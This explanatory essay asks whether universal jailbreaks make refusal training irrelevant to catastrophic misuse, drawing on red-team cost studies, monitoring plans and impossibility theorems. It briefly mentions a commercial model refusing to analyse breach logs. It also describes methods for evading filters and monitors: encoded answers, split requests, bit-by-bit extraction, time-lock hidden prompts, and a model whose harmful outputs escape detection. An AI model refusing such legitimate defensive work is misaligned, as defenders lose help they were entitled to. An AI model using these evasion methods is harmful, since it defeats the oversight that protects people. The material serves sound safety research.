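# Whether universal jailbreakability makes refusal training irrelevant to catastrophic risk

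## The argument from jailbreaks to capability limits

Refusal training teaches an AI model to decline harmful requests. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to keep their models from helping with crimes, including the rare ones that could kill very large numbers of people. A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Testers have found jailbreaks for nearly every model they have examined. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attack work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that his team had broken every model it tried.

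Some people conclude from this record that refusals do nothing against catastrophic misuse, and that a model is safe only if it lacks the dangerous ability. AI companies used to say that their models had no dangerous biological capabilities. By August 2025, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have enough of these capabilities to help extremists, though not states. These companies now have to show that their models are safe despite what the models can do, and if this conclusion is right, the safeguards they rely on are not enough.

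### Refusal training and the other safeguards

A developer first trains a model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model has broad abilities and no particular tendency to refuse requests. A second stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate desired answers to example requests, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the developer trains the model to increase a score based on their preferences. In a newer variant, another AI system compares the answers, guided by written principles.

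According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities intact. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo that safety training.

Refusal training is also only one of several safeguards. For example, suppose a newspaper offers its subscribers a puzzle assistant that may give hints for the prize crossword but never answers. Refusal training makes the assistant itself decline when someone asks for 14 across. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Here it would block any reply containing a word from the day's grid, even if the assistant had failed to refuse. In monitoring, staff or software search the logs afterwards for subscribers whose questions, taken together, would complete the puzzle. A ban closes such a subscriber's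 account, and an identity check prevents the same person from signing up again under another name.

A cleverly worded prompt can get past the assistant, and sometimes the classifier too, but it has no direct effect on a passport check.

The newspaper could instead train an assistant that cannot solve crosswords. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls building a model without the harmful knowledge "shaping" its capabilities. It calls the earlier approach, keeping users away from what the model can do, "gating" them.

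### The vocabulary of the dispute

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. In the crossword case, it might be a wording that extracts the answer to 14 across in today's puzzle but to no other clue. A universal jailbreak can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain, like a preamble that a subscriber can paste in front of any clue on any day. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly as an automatic or trivially easy procedure that turns any question into a prompt whose answer is as good as unrestricted access would give.

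Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder class, the minor jailbreak. Developers often set classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets through only those requests. So the fact that someone has jailbroken a model is, by itself, weak evidence of danger. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take its model Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that the company placed in this mildest class.

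Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. The crossword solver's other tools are a dictionary and a search engine, and if the paper prints the solution on its back page, the assistant provides no uplift. Uplift therefore changes over time even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, published in July 2026, gives the example of a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that exposed the flaw before anyone knew of it would rank as severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero now that every scanner detects the flaw.

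Developers tie their precautions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger protections. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

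A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a deployment's risk is acceptably low. An inability argument is that the model cannot help cause the harm. The newspaper would make one by giving its assistant a hundred old prize puzzles and showing that it fails to solve them. A safeguards argument is that the model could help cause the harm, but safeguards keep the risk low. To make one, the newspaper would admit that the assistant can solve the puzzles and show that getting an answer out of it takes longer than working out the clue.

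### The argument in five steps

Different writers hold different parts of the argument. Put together in its strongest form, it runs as follows.

1. People can bypass every model's safeguards.
2. Those who would attempt a catastrophe will bypass them.
3. Whoever does so gets the model's full capability.
4. So refusals do not lower catastrophic risk.
5. So a safety case must rest on inability.

Testers' results support the first step, and developers concede most of it. Anthropic says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Two of the four leading models in a 2026 comparison by the research group FAR.AI are partial exceptions. They withstood about 1,500 combinations of mostly public attacks, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* notes that the testers deliberately left out the harder method of adjusting each attempt in response to the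 previous refusal.

Step 2 relies on a selection effect. Anyone seriously trying to cause mass death has already accepted months of difficult and dangerous work, and a few hours of trying prompts adds little to that. Attackers also don't each need the skill to find a jailbreak, because one person can find it and others can copy or buy it. As some evidence that such obstacles don't deter people, Schulhoff writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that in live contests against commercial guardrail products, the guardrails slowed participants a little but did not dissuade them. However, the contestants had come to break things and had permission to do so, and a person who risks prison with each failed attempt may behave differently.

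The way refusal training works supports step 3. If training hides an ability but leaves it intact, anyone who gets past the training can still access that ability. This is true by definition for a universal jailbreak in the strict sense, but not for a narrow one.

Step 4 is the most important step in the argument. Refusals stop people who ask once and give up, but those people were never going to carry out an attack that takes months. More dangerous users keep trying until they get through. A developer can therefore report that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests without having reduced catastrophic risk. If refusals don't reduce that risk, the developer has to show that the model couldn't have helped with an attack even if it had complied.

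As worded, however, step 5 does not follow from step 4. Step 4 is about refusals, which are only one of several safeguards. To reach step 5, the argument needs the much broader premise that nothing a developer does around a capable model lowers the risk, not even measures that no prompt can switch off.

### Claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that refusal training is irrelevant is therefore separate from the claim that all safeguards are irrelevant. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, so each needs its own evidence. A test in which an attacker gets past refusals within minutes supports the first claim, but it doesn't show whether an identity check would have kept the attacker out. A classifier that withstands attacks for a week is evidence against the second claim but is consistent with the first.

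Almost nobody in the industry disputes that refusal training is insufficient alone, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum typically combine several layers of safeguards for that reason. The claim that refusal training is worthless against catastrophe is stronger. It implies that a developer could remove refusal training, leave everything else in place, and see no change in catastrophic risk.

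The claim that universal jailbreakability makes refusal training irrelevant overlooks how refusals interact with monitoring. A person who has to try forty wordings before one works leaves forty suspicious entries in the logs. Without refusal training, the first plain question gets an answer, which leaves far less evidence for monitoring. Refusals could therefore lower the risk even if they never stop a determined attacker by themselves. How much they lower it is an empirical question, and the reduction may be close to zero where nobody reads the logs.

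"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to catastrophic risk only. Refusal training might fail completely against a well-organised terrorist group and still be worth having because it prevents ordinary harm.

### Few attackers, and one success is enough

Everyday misuse, such as spam or petty fraud, involves many offenders who each cause a small part of the total harm, so a barrier that stops nine in ten of them prevents roughly nine tenths of the damage. In catastrophic misuse, however, a single success may cause all of the harm.

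Suppose that *n* groups try, that each would succeed if it got past the safeguards, and that the safeguards stop each group independently with probability *s*. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − *sⁿ*.

With *s* = 0.9 and 200 groups, at least one group is practically certain to succeed, so the leaky barrier barely reduces the risk. The chance falls to about 41% with five groups and 10% with one. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the number of attackers matters, which the five-step argument leaves out. One success is enough, which supports the argument, but the small number of attackers weakens it, because an imperfect barrier is most useful when few people test it.

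The assumption of independence fails once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because *s* then falls for every group at once and stays low until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The risk therefore depends on how quickly the developer fixes it as well as on how strong the barrier is.

The more severe the harm, the more usefulness one should be willing to give up to prevent it. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, prefers measures that limit harm or respond to it, because limits on capability remove good uses along with bad ones. But it accepts that even fairly blunt limits on capability may be worth that loss when the harms are severe. This is the most moderate argument for something like step 5, and it does not assume that refusals are worthless.

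### Defence outside the model

The best-known case against relying on the model's own behaviour is *AI safety is not a model property*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on context that the model does not have. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malice is in the web page or attachment behind it, which the model never sees. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails. They think the same is true of biology, where most of what a would-be attacker needs to ask concerns bioengineering in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helps an attacker would mean making it refuse questions about the whole field.

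This argument does not depend on jailbreaks. The 2024 essay calls them potentially fixable, and the problem it describes would remain if they were fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor propose defending the places where attackers use a model's output, for instance with email scanners. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they apply this approach to biological weapons and recommend controls at the points where an attacker would have to obtain materials.

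Narayanan and Kapoor do not support the five-step argument. They say that aligning models is not useless, and they think a company that can review an account's hundreds of queries has a far easier task than a model judging one query at a time. The later essay grants that alignment can create friction against casual offenders. Their reasoning also counts against step 5. If the danger lies in how someone combines harmless abilities, there may be no separate dangerous ability to remove, and a model unable to help an attacker would also be unable to help a vaccine laboratory. They also object to restricting capabilities at the source because defenders would lose good tools. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example. After an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, a commercial model refused to analyse the logs, and Hugging Face used an open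 model instead.

The main question is how far the point about context applies to catastrophic risk. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model while others belong elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A model can usefully decline to help with the hardest steps towards a mass-casualty weapon if they involve questions that look alarming even without context, but it mostly cannot if they consist of routine laboratory troubleshooting.

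### Managing misuse with breakable models

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accepts step 1 but denies that the rest follows. Redwood studies how to safely use AI systems that nobody can fully trust. Greenblatt assumes that models are no harder to jailbreak than those of early 2024, and that turning an amateur into a biological threat would take at least hundreds of exchanges with the model, much as it would take many hours of an expert's advice.

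Greenblatt's plan begins with a capability limit. The developer keeps the relevant biology out of the general model's training data and offers it only through a separate service for people who need it. That service checks passports and costs more. Several different AI monitors watch the traffic, and human experts read whatever the monitors rate as most suspicious. Anyone the experts catch trying to misuse the service, or even just jailbreak it, permanently loses access, and the company refers evidence of bioterrorism to the FBI. The plan also includes refusal training, but Greenblatt describes it as somewhat useful and not very important to the plan. He comes close to holding that refusal training hardly matters, though safeguards as a whole matter a great deal.

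A small calculation carries the argument. If the monitors catch each harmful query with probability *p*, and the attacker needs *k* queries, the chance of catching the attacker before the end is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

Greenblatt takes *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 100, meaning that monitors catch 5% of harmful queries and an attacker needs to make 100 of them. Because the attacker must evade detection on every query, the monitors catch 99.4% of attackers, while human reviewers read only one query in a thousand.

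The result depends heavily on *k*. The same monitors catch 79% of attackers if 30 queries are enough, 40% if ten are enough, and 5% if a single brilliant answer is enough. Greenblatt names this as a possible crux, though he doubts that so few answers would help much. The formula also assumes that each query is independent. If an attacker finds a wording that reliably gets past both the model's refusals and the monitors, the risk of being caught doesn't build up with each query, and Greenblatt accepts that his plan would fail. He hopes that nobody can find such a wording without many trial runs, each of which risks a ban.

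Even if each attacker is likely to fail, one of many may succeed. On Greenblatt's figures, there is roughly a 70% chance that at least one of 200 independent attackers would succeed. To guard against this, he proposes that the company shut down the service or make its monitoring much stricter if more than three FBI investigations into attempted weapons-building with its models are open at once. This works only if investigators catch the first attackers and the company then does what it promised.

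Greenblatt thinks developers can tolerate more misuse in hacking than in biology, because a model does its damage in hacking mainly by making labour cheaper. Keeping losses from hacking under $100 million might mean holding misuse below 100,000 queries, while in biology a few hundred could be too many. He says his measures do not help with open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and alter these models' trained parameters, so the developer has no logs to read and no accounts to close.

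The large developers have settled on a similar position, though they put more trust in safeguards that act on each exchange. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) sets out the company's aim of making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and of monitoring closely enough to shut down the attacks that succeed. To help achieve this, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch black markets for them. OpenAI likewise describes a "layered safety stack" (Coulton, Bloomberg, 2025). Both companies have a commercial stake in this view, since a strict requirement that models be unable to cause catastrophic harm would keep their most capable models off the market. Their evidence therefore deserves close scrutiny, though the commercial stake does not settle who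 is right.

### What would test each step

Mathematical results can show whether an unbreakable safeguard is possible in principle, and red-team tests (authorised attempts to break a system) show how much skill, time and money a break takes in practice. Both bear on step 1. The resources a break takes matter more to the argument than whether one is possible, because step 2 compares those resources with what attackers have. Clymer and colleagues, for example, imagine a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Records of real misuse also bear on step 2, since they can reveal whether people persist, go elsewhere or stop after a model refuses them.

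Testing step 3 requires trials with human subjects. A beginner may still fail at the lab work after getting all the information a jailbroken model can provide, and only a comparison with people who lack the model can measure how much it helps. Researchers test step 4 with risk models that combine the number of attackers, their persistence, how long safeguards delay them and how quickly vulnerabilities are fixed.

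Step 5 needs a different kind of evidence, about whether developers can remove a dangerous ability without ruining the model and whether the ability stays gone. Open-weight releases are the hardest test, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the ability back in. The Fable 5 order is a relevant policy example, since it shows what happened when a government treated one reported jailbreak as reason enough to restrict a model.

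## Mathematical results on whether safeguards can be made unbreakable

Testers have jailbroken nearly every model, which supports step 1 but doesn't rule out a better safeguard that nobody could get past. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove whether such a safeguard is possible. Their main results concern the trained model, filters on its answers and filters on its prompts.

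### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study refusal training and similar methods. They treat a model as a probability distribution P over texts. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good), and the average score of the model's next sentence measures how well it behaves. They then split the model in two:

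P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component whose average score after any prompt is γ or worse, where γ is negative. P₊ is the rest. The weight α is P₋'s share before any prompt, and refusal training makes α small. For the crossword assistant, P₋ would be an assistant that gives away answers.

The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that the components stay distinguishable. If P₋ writes a text, each new sentence must on average be likelier under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β in the natural logarithm of the probabilities. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

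(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. In plain words, if training leaves a behaviour any probability at all, a long enough prompt can draw it out.

The proof works like updating odds on evidence. A model continues the text it is given. Text that is likely under P₋ and unlikely under P₊ is evidence that the text comes from P₋, so the model's next sentence comes increasingly from P₋. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by roughly e^β. Because the odds grow exponentially, the number of sentences needed to elicit a behaviour grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

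Tests on Meta's Llama models suggested values of β between 5 and 20 and of log 1/α between 18 and 30. With β = 5, ε = 0.1 and α at one in 100 million, the bound is (18.4 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5 = 4.4, so five sentences are enough. Six are enough if α is one in 10 billion, and seven if it is one in a trillion. So if a developer makes the behaviour a hundred times rarer, the attacker needs about one more sentence. With β = 20, two sentences are enough in all three cases.

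Other precautions force the user to write a longer prompt but do not make jailbreaks impossible. Fixed safety instructions placed before the user's text increase the required length roughly in proportion to their own length. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log *n*)/β sentences, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers at β = 5. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text it continues, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a guardrail, but a limit of a few sentences would make most uses of a model impractical.

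They also found that β was about five times smaller in a model without refusal training. From this they conjecture that refusal training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which would offset part of the benefit. The conjecture rests on two behaviours, neither related to weapons.

The split into components is an idealisation. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so the experiments used a second model trained to behave badly as a stand-in. The score also measures how a model behaves, not how capable it is. The theorem therefore shows that a prompt can make a model behave badly, but step 3 also requires the model to be competent.

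### Judging answers by their meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that reads a model's answers and blocks those with a forbidden meaning. They begin with programs, since models write code. By Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. So no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless.

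Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. The theorem also rules out only filters that sort every program correctly. A filter that blocks every program it cannot verify as safe would let no harmful programs through, though it would block many useful ones.

Their own theorem covers texts of limited length. Let Σⁿ be all texts of at most *n* tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and let A be the texts the filter allows. The theorem has three assumptions:

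- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes.
- The user may know a code that the filter does not.
- A harmful text in code still counts as harmful if the reader can decode it.

Then A = ∅ or A = Σⁿ, so the filter must block everything or allow everything. To prove this, suppose the filter allows text *x* and blocks text *y*. Some reversible code turns *y* into *x*, so *x* might be an encoded version of *y*, which the reader might be able to decode. The filter must therefore block *x* too, which contradicts the supposition.

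The result is this broad because it allows any code. But a user would already need the harmful text to design a code that turns it into a particular innocent sentence. Real attackers therefore have to use general-purpose codes, whose output often looks odd enough for a filter to notice. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the strict result does not cover a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together.

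Their other argument is harder to answer. A harmful answer can often be split into harmless parts. A user can ask for each part in a separate conversation and then combine them, so a filter that checks one answer at a time is never given the whole. But someone who knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them already has much of the expertise, so this route helps a skilled attacker more than a beginner.

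In the most extreme case, the filter permits only two replies, and a user whose prompts get through can still extract any text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, 1,000 characters would take 8,000 queries. This counts as a bypass under the theorem. But if monitors had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of catching each query, they would catch the user before the extraction finished 99.97% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and borrow methods from that field, such as access controls and user monitoring.

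### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers keep classifiers small so that they are cheap to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that being weaker than the model can be fatal to a filter. They rely on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set number of steps to solve but that its author can solve quickly. The puzzle is to compute

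r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring *r* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Take *n* = 77, *r* = 3 and *t* = 10. An outsider squares ten times, reducing by 77 as they go, and gets 4. The author knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use this to shrink the exponent from 1,024 to 4, so two squarings give the same answer. With primes hundreds of digits long and *t* in the billions, the author still finishes almost at once, while everyone else has to work through the squarings one after another.

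Now let G be a source of innocent prompts that vary enough to hide a message in. For any such G and any ordinary model M, Ball and colleagues construct a source of adversarial prompts G′ and a modified model M′. For every harmful request *m* in a given set, and every filter F that runs in less than about *t*^c steps for some constant *c* below 1,

|Pr[F flags a prompt from G′(m)] − Pr[F flags a prompt from G]| ≤ λ^(−Ω(1)).

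The parameter λ sets the size of the numbers in the puzzle. As λ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the filter can hardly distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

To build such a prompt, the attacker encrypts *m* with the puzzle's solution as the key, which produces what look like random digits. The attacker then gives these digits to a program that writes prompts, replacing the random digits it would normally use to help choose its words. The result might read like a question about gardening. M′ recovers the digits from the wording and does the squarings to get the key, which the filter does not have time to do. M′ then decrypts *m* and answers it.

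The argument's weak point is M′, which is built to look for hidden messages. The original model would answer the gardening question. The theorem therefore rules out a filtering method that works for every possible model, but it doesn't rule out a good filter for a particular model. Ball and colleagues admit that M′ is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before, citing the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that today's models resemble M′.

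A companion theorem on output filters describes a malicious model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem is more relevant to the fear that a model will deceive its operators than to the case of a person seeking harmful instructions, because that person has to be able to understand the answer.

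Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot replace a model's own good judgement, which makes their theorem hard to use as an argument against refusal training. In the construction, M′ answers the hidden request *m* as M would have answered it openly, so if M refuses *m*, M′ refuses it too. The attacker therefore needs a request that defeats the refusal training as well as the filter. By Wolf and colleagues' theorem, such a request may well exist, but the attacker still has to find it.

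### Whether the cryptographic assumption still holds

The main theorem about prompts assumes that nobody can speed up repeated squaring much without knowing the factors of *n*. This assumption is about the number of steps, not how long each one takes. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle of this kind that he meant to last 35 years, but a programmer solved it with 3.5 years of computing, according to the security company Sophos. Similar assumptions have failed outright. Peikert and Tang broke one based on lattices, a different mathematical structure, in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*. A large enough quantum computer would also break the squaring puzzle, by factoring *n*.

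In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption system that also depends on the difficulty of factoring. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that the rumours were false. Anthropic had just published papers on lattice-based encryption, and the attack in them would need a quantum computer and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A day later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posing no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes the warnings to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thinks "cracked" is the wrong word for them.

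As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly broken the assumption, though it looks less secure than it did. If it failed, a filter might solve the puzzle quickly, and this proof would no longer work. Ball and colleagues have a second version that needs only a much weaker assumption, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. But in that version the model and the attacker share a secret key, which is even further from ordinary misuse. Lattice-based time-lock puzzles also exist, but it is an open question whether the main theorem can be proved using them.

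### Results from 2026

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) extends the negative results to wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. A wrapper cannot eliminate every failure if it leaves safe prompts usable and is continuous, meaning that it treats similar prompts similarly. This is because a continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave unchanged the borderline prompts that safe ones come arbitrarily close to. A filter that refuses prompts outright is not continuous, so a result of this kind does not cover it.

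*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for smoothing, a family of defences that randomly alter copies of a prompt and combine the model's responses. The alterations are meant to disrupt attacks but not honest questions. These guarantees do not contradict the impossibility theorems, because they hold only for attacks that meet certain conditions.

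*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested directly whether attacks that work through meaning satisfy the theorems' preconditions. It audited six defences that act on prompts, using six open-weight models and 13,800 evaluation records. Within one type of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. This suggests that the model's own training provides some of the protection, at least when the alternative is a defence of this kind.

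### The existence of a bypass and its cost

The impossibility theorems address whether a jailbreak exists, but step 2 of the argument depends on how hard one is to find. For example, a stolen bank card has a correct four-digit PIN, but if the card locks after three wrong guesses, a thief who guesses at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in.

A short prompt can still be hard to find. There are astronomically many sets of five sentences, and the bound does not identify one that works. But attackers don't search blindly, and Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long texts generated by P₋ will work. With their estimates for Llama 2 (β = 20 and a variance of 50 per sentence), five sentences from P₋ would succeed at least nine times in ten. Text from their stand-in for P₋ did draw out bad behaviour within a few sentences. They could train that stand-in because Llama 2's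 weights are public, whereas someone attacking a closed model has to use a rougher substitute. The difficulty of finding a working prompt therefore depends on what the attacker has access to, and only measurements on deployed systems can show how hard it is.

The theorems also treat the safeguard as fixed, whereas a real operator bans accounts and patches weaknesses. After each patch, the theorems still imply that another bypass exists, so patching never brings the risk to zero. But the attacker has to find the new bypass, perhaps from a new account and while the operator watches for similar attempts. None of the three main results includes a penalty for failed attempts, although Greenblatt's plan depends on such a penalty.

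Finally, the proofs concern extracting answers from a model, and those answers can be no better than the model's knowledge allows. If a model never learned some piece of biology, it can't reliably write correct instructions about it, and using a code or a time-lock puzzle won't change that. The theorems therefore leave room for an inability argument, but they don't show that developers can build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge and is still useful.

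## Red-team tests: what it costs to break a deployed model

The proofs don't show how hard it is to jailbreak a real model. Red teams try to measure this by attacking a deployed model and recording the hours or money they spend before they succeed. The result depends heavily on what they count as success. Getting one forbidden answer often takes little effort. Finding a method that works on most dangerous requests in a field takes more, and getting a model to carry out a long cyberattack from start to finish takes even more.

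### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The institute's testers, posing as attackers, found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. This supports step 3 of the argument as well as step 1, although the institute warns that a model's compliance does not show whether a novice could use the answers.

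An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made one model comply with biological misuse requests. Getting another model, released six months later, to comply with such requests took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack.

The improvement was also narrow. Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies had built extra defences for a small set of requests and relied mostly on the model's own training for the rest. The time also varied by developer, from 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models.

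The institute compared models' robustness in a public attack contest with their scores on a hard science exam, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies recalled that some people had expected smarter models to see through attacks without extra help. The institute attributes robustness mostly to how much effort a developer puts into building and testing defences. So developers can't expect refusals to become reliable merely because models become more capable.

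In April 2026, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That is close to the time the better-defended model had taken in the earlier comparison, but defences may still have improved, because Davies says his team answers each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. Automated attacks are also making jailbreaks easier to find. A time in hours therefore applies only to particular attackers testing a particular model at one moment, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

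### The price of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research group FAR.AI, measured in dollars what it costs to break a deployed model. In July 2026, the team ran 1,500 attacks, built mostly from public material, against four leading models. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

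The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tried the promising ones on 24 more, and ran only the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72. An answer counted as a success if it was relevant, specific enough to act on, and contained at least half of the harmful content on a checklist for that request. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

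| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 to find, if one exists. The estimate rests on a standard rule for experiments with no successes. If 3 in every 1,000 random attacks worked, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is

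0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

After 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks work. Someone drawing attacks from the same pool would have to try more than 300 on average, at a cost of at least $14,200. This minimum depends on the size of the experiment as well as the strength of the model. If the team had tried only 100 attacks and all had failed, it would have been about a tenth as high.

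The $14,200 also comes from a stricter calculation than the $58 and $278. It includes the attacker's cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and it discounts near-identical jailbreaks. On this calculation, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The two strongest models are therefore at least 69 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain and at least 139 times in chemistry.

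In biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5 either. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every domain. The technical results don't support that claim for biology, at least not at the 75% standard.

However, grading errors may partly explain the biology result. The team checked its automated grader against human judgements of 600 responses. The grader rarely flagged a harmless response, but it missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% standard. Attacks could still meet the standard, as ten of the expert's did on the older Grok 4.3. This doubt applies less to the clean records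 of Claude and GPT, because the human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 responses from earlier models in those two families.

Timm and colleagues also ran their 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, about two months after the UK institute had found one in six hours. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between. But FAR.AI's tests left out adaptive attacks, which tend to be the most effective against well-defended models, so its team presents the leaderboard as a minimum standard. The $14,200 is the least that one unsophisticated search method would cost, and a skilled attacker might find a cheaper one.

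### What classifiers changed

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic added classifiers to its Claude models in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced similar layers two months later.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the difference classifiers make. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework but not making chemical weapons. It uses the rules to generate example conversations and trains the classifiers on those. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with the first generation of them.

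The model's own refusals stopped only about 14% of the attacks, which fits the view that refusal training is weak against people who know how to get past it. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the remaining attacks, which is evidence that safeguards are not all equally weak. These figures are Anthropic's own, but the UK institute also found that protection against biological misuse improved after companies added more layers.

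Anthropic held a contest that paid outsiders to attack its first classifiers, and they found one universal jailbreak. Later tests showed that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer. Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that reads both together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power.

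To reduce the computation needed, Anthropic added a first check, called a probe, that screens every conversation. The probe uses the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes an answer, so it needs hardly any extra computation. It sends suspicious conversations to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Because a false alarm from the probe only triggers this second check, the probe can be oversensitive without annoying many users.

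Testers spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

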